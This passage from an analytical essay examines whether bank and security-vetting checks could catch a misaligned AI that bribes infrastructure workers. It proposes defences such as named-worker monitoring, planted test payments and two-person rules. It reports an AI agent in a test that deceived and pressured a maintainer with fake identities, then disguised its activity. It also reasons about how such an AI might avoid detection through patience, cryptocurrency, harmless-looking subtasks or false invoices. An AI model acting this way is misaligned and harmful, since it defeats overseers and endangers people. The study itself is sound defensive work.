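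Karnofsky thinks the authorities could find such a scheme very hard to detect, because everything would officially belong to a human. An ally who profits from an AI's invention would also get the money from ordinary customers, so no bank would handle a payment from the AI. That kind of reward suits someone who can run a business. The crane technician is useful for his access to a port, so a plain payment seems more likely for him.

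An AI might also seek help from governments rather than individual workers. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, researcher Carl Shulman discusses an AI that offers technology and other advantages to countries that cooperate with it. Bank monitoring would be a poor safeguard in that case, since a cooperating government also controls its country's FIU.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argues in a podcast interview published as *Transcript* that a superintelligence would not be satisfied with acting only through humans. If he is right, an AI might need bribed workers for only a short time. Bank monitoring is badly suited to detecting a short scheme, because a bank can take 79 days to report a payment.

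These are arguments about future systems, and Karnofsky describes the detailed scenarios as speculative.

### What AI agents can do with money

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent security, defines an "autonomous financial agent" as one that holds a wallet, an account or payment credentials and makes transactions without a person approving each one.

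The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested some of the skills involved. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes RepliBench, a set of tasks that an AI would need to complete to copy itself across the internet, including passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves to new machines and stay there.

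The 60% is the success rate across several kinds of task, not for identity checks alone. The tests are also simplified, and AISI thought at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. But models have become much better since summer 2025, so these results probably understate what the best current models can do.

In a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with six providers of domain-name and tunnelling services, which make a computer reachable from the internet. It also passed four automated checks meant to keep out software, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Such services usually ask for much less than a bank does, so this is only weak evidence that a model could open a bank account.

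Some companies are building payment systems specifically for AI agents. Ramesh (2026), in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, describes a network where programs make small payments to each other and build reputations without human involvement. Although these payments aren't bribes, an AI could earn an income from them.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) warns that agents that have bank accounts and can hire people could use their money to pursue harmful goals. It proposes payment software that limits what an agent can buy, and designated bodies that can halt a dangerous agent's transactions. These limits could work well for agents that use the software, but a misaligned AI would have a reason to pay some other way.

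There are also a few signs that agents might seek money without instructions. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) cites an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during training, although its task did not require this. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that agents on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, discussed the need to build up money in wallets outside human control. The posts are weaker evidence than the mining, because they are only talk and a person can tell an agent what to post.

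### Agents that hire people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs and pay people to do them. Its page *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles. The site holds the payer's money in escrow until the worker has done the job. In one early listing that Krook quotes, an agent advertised the job of handing "my human David" a cold Pepsi at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30.

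*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) studied 303 listings from the site's first weeks, with median pay of $25 per worker. About a third of the listings (99) came through channels built for software. This suggests that an AI posted some of them but doesn't prove it, since a person can use those channels too. The site labelled all 99 as posted by a human, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether a person or a program was hiring them.

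AI employers still seem to be a minority. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports a later analysis of 779 listings, in which Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, found that 87% were labeled "human" and 9% were labeled as an agent or bot. Nobody can verify the labels, and the February study suggests they miss some agents. But the site's founder also said most listings come from people who run or use agents.

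Some people will do an odd job for very little money. One listing in Porto offered €9 to anyone who would walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and film it. Someone did it, although the listing gave no reason for the task. Walking in circles is harmless, so this is weak evidence that a crane technician would move the wrong container, but it shows that a person may follow a stranger's instructions without knowing what they are for.

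Mehta and Deshkumar also found less innocent listings, including offers to pay people for opening accounts in bulk and for posing as someone else in job interviews. One automated system posted seven listings asking people to telephone a particular organisation and send their answers straight back to the software. However, employers had filled less than 1% of the places they advertised on the site.

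The researchers also tested seven simple screening rules, such as searching for requests to move the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 listings, of which 51 were abusive, a precision of 98% compared with reportedly about 5% for bank alerts. Much of the difference comes from the base rate, because about one listing in six was abusive. The abuse was also crude, and the researchers wrote the rules after studying the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones.

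A hiring site has one large advantage over a bank, because it sees a description of the job as well as the payment. The technician's bank sees only the word "consulting". A payer can lie to a hiring site too, but must still describe what the worker has to do.

### An AI that put pressure on a person

The closest known case to an AI corrupting someone involved no money. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test in July 2026 in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour.

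An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real, public software project. The code needed approval from a human maintainer, so the agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

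AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. AISI warned that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, or how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional.

The test is good evidence that a model will sometimes manipulate a person to complete a task. The agent used false identities and pressure, but AISI describes no offer of money, so the test isn't evidence of bribery. An agent that will deceive a maintainer might also pay one, but nobody has shown this.

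### What could make an AI's payments harder to notice

An AI might be more patient than a human criminal. Cold Takes imagines AIs that mostly behave well for years while they wait for a chance to act together. A payer in no hurry could avoid the sudden changes that make a bank suspicious. This is conjecture, and the agent in the July test was impatient, going from a security puzzle to harassing a stranger within about three days.

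Scale could also help an AI. Karnofsky estimates that a developer could use the computing power that trained a human-level AI to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That would be enough to study every port worker in the world individually. The estimate depends on many assumptions, but an AI could probably manage far more recruits than a human handler.

Each additional recruit is also another person who could expose the scheme. If each recruit has an independent 2% chance of leading investigators to it, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 recruits will. Scale therefore helps the AI much less if one discovery leads to the others.

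An AI would probably know the published warning signs better than most criminals do, because regulators print lists of them for banks and language models learn from enormous amounts of public text. No published test has measured whether this knowledge would help an AI with bribery. Each bank also sets its own unpublished rules and thresholds, and some signs, such as a deposit too large for a technician's wage, are hard to avoid even for someone who knows them.

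Finally, the worker may not know he is doing anything wrong. Krook describes an agent that divides a crime into small jobs, each legal and innocent by itself, and gives each to a different person. A worker who suspects nothing has no reason to report the offer or act nervous. The Porto listing somewhat supports this idea, but the method works less well for infrastructure. A technician knows which containers he is supposed to move, and a request to ignore an alarm is hard to present as harmless work such as market research.

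### What could make them easier to notice

An AI has no legal identity, and banks must identify their customers, so it can't open an account in its own name. To make a payment, it needs a false identity, a cryptocurrency wallet or somebody else's account. Krook notes that an agent on an ordinary freelance site depends on a user's card details or login. The account's owner may notice strange payments, and banks look for customers who pass on other people's money.

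The legal obstacle is well established, but its practical effect is less certain. The TD Bank case shows that banks can miss large-scale use of other people's accounts. Karnofsky even treats human ownership as an advantage for the AI. Cryptocurrency weakens the obstacle further, since anyone can create a wallet without showing a passport.

An AI also has to approach people who don't know it, and any of them may report the offer. If 5% of those approached did so, an AI that approached 20 workers would have a 64% chance of being reported at least once. Russian handlers who recruit strangers online face the same risk. The software maintainer's refusal is some evidence that people resist, but it is the only example here that involves an AI, so it isn't enough to estimate how often they do. An AI could advertise instead, as agents do on RentAHuman, but an advertisement for a crane technician at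 a particular port would attract attention.

The KGB could hand Aldrich Ames an envelope of cash, but an AI would need another person to do that. Everything an AI does remotely leaves a digital record, because its messages and transfers pass through phones, servers and payment networks. The seized EncroChat and Sky ECC messages show how revealing these records can be, but investigators usually need a suspect before they can use them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) adds that a log may prove that a program performed an action, but not who is accountable for it.

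The most distinctive difference is that the company running an AI may have a log of its actions, and sometimes of its written reasoning. Banks have no comparable record for a human criminal. After the July test, AISI used software and expert readers to search the records of all 122 runs. The search found unauthorised actions, including some in runs that had raised no alarm.

AISI's general security monitoring, rather than the logs, raised the first alarm. On 28 July it detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, three days after the behaviour began. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has since decided to monitor such tests while they run. A developer with millions of users would face the same base-rate problem as a bank, because nearly all of its logs record innocent activity. Logs are also useless if the AI runs on a computer its developer doesn't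 control.

The third premise therefore looks plausible where banks are concerned. An AI's $8,000 would look much the same in the technician's account as a smuggler's $8,000, and an AI might choose its payments more carefully. Discovery is more likely to come from people who refuse, hiring sites that check the job description, or developers who read their logs. Banks' low interception rates don't measure how well these would work.

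### Who has something to fear

Krook considers who would be liable if an AI agent arranged a crime that its user did not ask for. The user did not intend the crime, the developer did not foresee it, and the law does not treat the AI as a person. Only the worker might be guilty, depending on what he knew. Krook argues that there is no deterrent without liability.

A worker who knows that he is taking a bribe can still go to prison. Suppose the technician would consider a conviction as bad as losing $500,000, counting his job, pension and freedom. If he thinks the chance of conviction is 1%, the expected cost is $5,000 and the $8,000 looks worth taking, but at 2% the expected cost is $10,000, which is more than he would be paid.

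Few people calculate like this, and many would refuse any bribe. But the example shows that a small chance of a severe penalty, such as Jinchao Wei's 200-month sentence, can outweigh a modest bribe. The AI could offer the technician more money, but a larger payment is easier for his bank and his colleagues to notice.

Deterrence also makes recruiting more dangerous for the payer, because a payer who meets more refusals has to approach more people. Let *a* be the chance that a worker accepts an offer and *r* the chance that he reports it. If the AI approaches workers one at a time, the chance that somebody accepts before anybody reports is

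*a* ÷ (*a* + *r*)

With *a* at 5% and *r* at 2%, this is 71%. If fear of prison cuts *a* to 1%, it falls to 33%, even though banks intercept no more money than before. These numbers are invented, and a report helps only if someone acts on it. The real effect on bribery could be much smaller, since there is little evidence that anti-money-laundering controls reduce crime.

Prison does not deter workers who don't know that they are helping with a crime. Krook suggests holding them liable regardless of intent (strict liability) where the risks are common knowledge. That would give people a reason to ask questions before accepting an unexplained job. It could also punish people who were deceived, which seems harsh when they often can't tell whether a person or a program has hired them. Krook notes that a worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may already be liable.

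The AI itself cannot be imprisoned, although a Russian intelligence officer in Moscow also has little to fear from a Polish court. Discovery could still lead the AI's developer to retrain it or shut it down, but whether that prospect would restrain it is conjecture. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in the July test, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

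## Monitoring a few thousand named workers instead of every bank customer

The fourth premise is that whoever monitors infrastructure workers has no better means than the banks, but some of the banks' difficulties come from monitoring every customer. A port or government agency could monitor a short list of workers who have agreed to checks, and it would know much more about them than a bank knows about most of its customers.

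### What a short list changes

| | A bank | An agency with a named list |
|---|---|---|
| People watched | Millions of customers | A few thousand workers who have agreed to checks |
| Bribed workers among them (invented) | 5 in 5 million | 5 in 5,000 |
| Knowledge of income | What reaches its own accounts | Salary, overtime and declared second jobs |
| Knowledge of the work | A job title at most | Shifts, duties and access |
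| Records | Every payment through its own accounts | Reports from many banks, credit reports and public records |
| Time for each alert | About an hour | Several days |

The difference in base rate has the largest effect. Suppose a check flags half of all bribed workers and 2% of everyone else. It would produce about 100,000 alerts if applied to the bank's 5 million customers, and one in 40,000 of those alerts would be right. It would produce about 102 alerts if applied to the 5,000 workers, and one in 41 would be right. The check is equally accurate in both cases, but the second list excludes 4,995,000 people who could not help the AI.

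The bank still has one big advantage because the payment passes through its own computers. An agency usually depends on somebody else to report it.

### What continuous evaluation covers

The United States already runs a large program of this kind, in which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) checks people who hold security clearances. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that about 948,000 contractor employees are enrolled. They make up roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a total of about 3.8 million people.

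DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* describes automated checks that search databases and produce alerts about terrorism, foreign travel, crime, financial activity, credit, public records and eligibility. Staff first decide whether an alert is valid and worth pursuing. Investigators then gather facts, and officials called adjudicators decide whether the person keeps the clearance.

The government distinguishes continuous evaluation, the automated record checks, from continuous vetting, which adds investigations and information from the person's agency. According to the Federal Register's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2024), the records include government financial databases, credit bureau data, and commercial databases of civil, criminal and tax records. Employees and their supervisors also fill in periodic surveys, which can add what people at work have noticed.

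SARs are among the financial records. A former investigator writes in ClearanceJobs that background investigators see any transaction a bank has flagged as suspicious, along with reports of cash transactions above $10,000 and cash purchases of instruments such as money orders. The automated checks added this information later. In 2021, the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting* reported that the next stage of the program would add checks for suspicious financial activity.

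Investigators don't normally see bank accounts, card spending or payment app transfers unless there are serious signs of crime or espionage. They also usually need the person's signature to get tax records, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Much Does the Government Actually Know About My Finances?*. So if the crane technician held a clearance and his bank did not report the $8,000, an investigator would probably have no record of it.

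A list is much more helpful once a report exists. American institutions file about 18 SARs a year for every 1,000 adults, so 5,000 workers might account for around 90. (The number of workers named would probably be smaller, because some SARs concern companies and others name the same person repeatedly.) One analyst could read all 90. The technician's name would already be on the list, so an automated search could find his report among 4.8 million others.

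The U.S. Code's *Requests by authorized investigative agencies* also allows the agency to request bank records and credit reports when it needs them for a security decision. The law applies to people who had to consent to the release of these records in order to see classified information. Their consent can last for up to three years after they lose access to that information, according to FindLaw's copy of the law. Under the U.S. Code, a bank may generally release a customer's records to the federal government only with the customer's authorization, a subpoena or summons, a search warrant, or a formal written request.

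Continuous evaluation relies on banks to notice a payment, so the fourth premise is close to true for that step. It is false for the later steps, because the agency can connect reports from different banks, compare them with the worker's job, and investigate.

However, many infrastructure workers are outside the program, which covers people who work for the federal executive branch or on its behalf. A crane technician at a commercial port might have no federal role, and his employer can't read SARs. Extending similar checks to him would require new arrangements, and probably new laws.

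### Five bribed workers out of 5,000

In the hypothetical workforce, 5 of the 5,000 workers have taken bribes. In a year, the checks flag 50% of those 5 (2.5 on average) and 2% of the other 4,995 (about 100), so only about 2.4% of the flagged workers have taken bribes.

At that precision, a bank with millions of customers would get more false alarms than it could investigate, but monitoring a few thousand workers produces only two alerts a week. Two full-time investigators, working about 3,300 hours a year between them, could spend 32 hours on each alert. They could ask the technician what he did for his $8,000, call the company that paid him, and check which containers he moved that month.

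The 50% detection rate is a guess, and the real rate could be far lower. The table keeps the false-positive rate at 2% and changes only the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Bribed workers flagged | All alerts | Precision | Chance of flagging at least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 100.0 | 0.05% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.25 | 100.2 | 0.25% | 23% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 100.4 | 0.5% | 41% |
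| 25% | 1.25 | 101.2 | 1.2% | 76% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 102.4 | 2.4% | 97% |

The workload is almost the same in every row, so a security office that handles 100 alerts a year can't tell from its caseload whether it flags half of the bribed workers or 1% of them.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) did a similar calculation for lie-detector tests, with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. A test that caught 80% of the spies would flag about 200 innocent people for each spy it caught. This assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning a 90% chance that the test rates a random spy as more suspicious than a random innocent employee. The council thought polygraphs were highly unlikely to be that accurate in practice.

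The hypothetical financial check flags only 40 innocent workers for each bribed one, assuming that it flags 50% of bribed workers and 2% of innocent ones. Under the council's simplest model, a check with those rates has an accuracy index of about 0.93, which is a lot to expect from credit reports and SARs.

Real programs can also produce many more alerts. Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in one quarter. The department has roughly 260,000 employees, so even with a large number of contractors, that is probably about one alert per person per quarter. The department rated 92% of the alerts as low risk, 6% as medium and 2% as high.

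High-risk alerts alone come to about 10,000 a quarter. At a similar rate, 5,000 workers would produce several hundred high-risk alerts a year rather than 100. The comparison is rough because the department's alerts also cover arrests and other matters unrelated to money, and one person can set off several alerts. Still, it suggests that a 2% false-positive rate requires narrow checks.

### Three workers and a deadline

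An AI may need several people at once, such as a technician to move a container, a guard to open a gate and a planner to change a record. Suppose it bribes three workers, the checks flag each with a probability of 50%, and investigators get to the truth in 60% of those cases. They then catch each worker with a probability of 30%. By the formula for repeated chances, the probability that they catch at least one is

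1 − 0.7³ = 66%

If the plan needs all three workers, one discovery in time could be enough to stop it. But suppose only a quarter of discoveries come before the harm. The chance of catching a given worker in time is then 7.5%, and the chance of catching at least one of the three in time is

1 − 0.925³ = 21%

Both results assume that the three detections are independent. If the AI paid all three workers in the same way, the results could fall as low as 30% and 7.5%. Both results also depend on the guess that investigators have a 30% chance of catching each worker. If that chance were only 1%, they would have a 3% chance of catching at least one worker and a less than 1% chance of doing so in time.

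Delay is a serious problem even with a short list. The technician's bank could take 79 days to report his payment. Reviews at the Department of Homeland Security took 13 days on average, so an agency working at that speed might not finish its review until 92 days after the payment.

Faster reviews would remove only a small part of this delay. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes a DCSA official who describes using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. But even an instant review would leave the 79 days before the bank's report. To save more time, the agency would have to learn of a payment directly, for example by having workers agree to share alerts from their own bank accounts.

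An alert also has to lead to a decision. An inspector general found that dozens of immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). The Department of Homeland Security disputed this, calling it "simply incorrect" to suggest that the employees had held national security positions for years without appropriate vetting.

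### What financial checks would miss

Monitoring a short list of workers instead of every bank customer doesn't make hidden payments appear in the records. If the AI pays the technician in bitcoin, or sends the money to a cousin who never agreed to checks, a search for the technician's name may find nothing.

Credit reports are little help in detecting illicit payments, because they show what people owe and not what they receive. They are probably better at identifying workers who need money, which could be useful before a worker takes a bribe. The 960th Cyberspace Wing quotes an official who encourages staff to report their own financial trouble and says they would most likely get some help. A technician whose employer has helped him with a debt has less reason to take $8,000 from a stranger.

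The agency may also accept a false explanation. According to ClearanceJobs, a flagged transaction is unlikely to affect a clearance if the person has a legal, credible and truthful explanation. An AI could support a false one by giving the technician a contract, invoices and even a finished consulting report. An investigator might discover the deception in 32 hours, but might not try if they had several hundred cases.

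Rewards need not be money either. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) studied 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Of the 67 who began in or after 1990, 68% received no payment. Money was a motive for 28% of the 67, compared with 41% and 45% in two earlier groups. Another motive was divided loyalties, at 22%. Others wanted recognition, wanted to please somebody or resented their employer.

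If people who help an AI were like these 67, a financial check that flagged everyone who was paid would still miss more than two thirds of them. A check that flagged half of the paid ones would flag only 16% of the whole group. But these 67 may understate how many of an AI's helpers would be paid. They include leakers, who generally don't ask for money, and authorities intercepted a quarter of the 67 before they passed on anything, perhaps before anyone had paid them. An AI that approaches strangers also can't appeal to a shared nationality or family tie, so it might rely on money more than a foreign government does.

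### What false alarms cost

In the hypothetical workforce, about 100 innocent workers a year have to explain their finances to an investigator. Over ten years, that could be nearly a fifth of the staff if the checks flagged a new random set of people each year.

An alert may disrupt these workers' jobs for longer than an afternoon. Jamison reports that unresolved alerts have stopped some contractors' employees from moving to new jobs or programs. An executive at the contractor MANTECH asked DCSA to say how long cases should take and to involve companies' security officers. DCSA has also had trouble contacting some of the people its alerts are about.

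The National Research Council warned that screening can lower morale and productivity, and that fear of a false result can deter good people from applying. A port with too few crane technicians might then rely on tired or inexperienced ones, which is itself a safety risk.

The council also warned that managers who trust a weak screening test may relax other precautions, so a bribed worker who passes could do more damage than if there had been no test. A port whose checks caught only 1% of bribes could plan for that if it knew the rate, but it might leave the technician to work alone if it believed the rate was 50%.

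The council noted that a test with a lenient threshold, which flags hardly anyone, could still deter wrongdoing as long as staff didn't know how lenient it was. The deterrent effect disappears once staff know that nobody ever fails.

### Measuring the detection rate with planted payments

An employer doesn't have to guess the detection rate. It could plant authorized test payments and count how many anybody notices.

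Suppose 200 of the 5,000 workers volunteer. Over a year, an independent team sends each of them one payment designed to look like a bribe, at a random time and from one of various companies. The analysts don't know who has volunteered. The team records whether each payment produces a bank alert, a SAR, an alert at the vetting agency and an inquiry, and how long each step takes. The volunteers then return the money.

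If 20 of the 200 payments led to an inquiry, the estimated detection rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%. If none did, the true rate for such payments would very likely be below 1.5%. So a fairly small test could distinguish a system that catches 1% of these payments from one that catches 10% or 50%, and it would also show where the process fails.

A port could not run the test alone, because banks are not allowed to tell it whether a SAR exists. FinCEN or the vetting agency would have to take part, and a few senior people at the banks would need to know. They would also have to mark the reports as tests afterwards, so that no volunteer is left with a false suspicion on file.

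Senator, Goldberg and colleagues did something similar with computer records in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, using data on about 5,500 employees of an unnamed organization. An independent "red team", playing the attacker, wrote scenarios based on real cases and added fake activity to the records of selected employees. It added 13 fake insiders in September 2012 and six in October, and the researchers received the answers only after submitting their results.

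One of their methods ranked all six of October's fake insiders among the most suspicious 5% of users. That 5% was about 275 people, of whom 2.2% were fake insiders, close to the precision in the invented workforce. Another method, which looked for unusual web use, did no better than chance because the fake insiders had done little on the web. A test therefore measures only how well a system detects the behavior that the testers thought of.

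Making the fake behavior realistic takes work. For *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues wrote their test cases as episodes of a fictional crime series, then turned the plots into data. A bank could add fictional payments to copies of its records in the same way, without moving any money. That would test its software cheaply, but it wouldn't show whether an analyst files a report or whether anyone acts on it.

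Planted payments also have precedents outside computing. Findley and colleagues tested banks with emails from real companies, but stopped at account opening. Some police forces test officers' honesty by having an undercover colleague give them a chance to steal or take a bribe. Planted payments would instead measure whether anyone notices a dishonest worker.

The results would need careful reading. Volunteers have no reason to hide the money, so the test could make the checks look better than they are. But volunteers also don't buy a new car or behave strangely at work, so the test would miss some of the signs that expose real bribes. A patient AI might also choose a payment method that the testers had not tried.

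### Tips and two-person rules

Tips can expose a fraud even if the payment is invisible, and they were the most common way that the workplace frauds in ACFE's survey came to light. Having a hotline for reporting suspicions seems to help. The frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organizations with a hotline and 17 months at those without one. The hotline may not explain the whole difference, because well-run employers are more likely to have one and also more likely to catch fraud in other ways.

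A two-person rule requires two people to act together on a dangerous step, such as releasing a sensitive container or switching off an alarm. The AI has to corrupt both of them or deceive the second, whatever reward it offers. The rule does not depend on anyone discovering the bribe first.

| Safeguard | Works if the payment is hidden? | Works if the reward isn't money? | Works before the harm? | Main cost |
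|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial checks | Rarely | No | Sometimes | Privacy and false alarms |
| Tips from colleagues | Yes, if they notice odd behavior | Yes | Sometimes | Distrust and mistaken accusations |
| Two-person rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless both people help | Staff time |

Two-person rules also make financial checks more useful. If every step in the AI's plan needs two workers instead of one, the AI has to bribe six people instead of three. With the same chances for each person as before, the probability of catching at least one rises from 66% to 88%, and the probability of catching one in time rises from 21% to 37%.

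Evidence from known frauds is less encouraging about whether extra accomplices make a scheme easier to catch. In ACFE's data, the median fraud lasted 12 months whether one person, two people, or three or more took part. The median loss was $324,000 for three or more people and $55,000 for one. Conspirators can cover for each other and may recruit someone they already trust. An AI that has to find two willing strangers on the same shift may lack that advantage, but it could ask the technician to recommend a friend.
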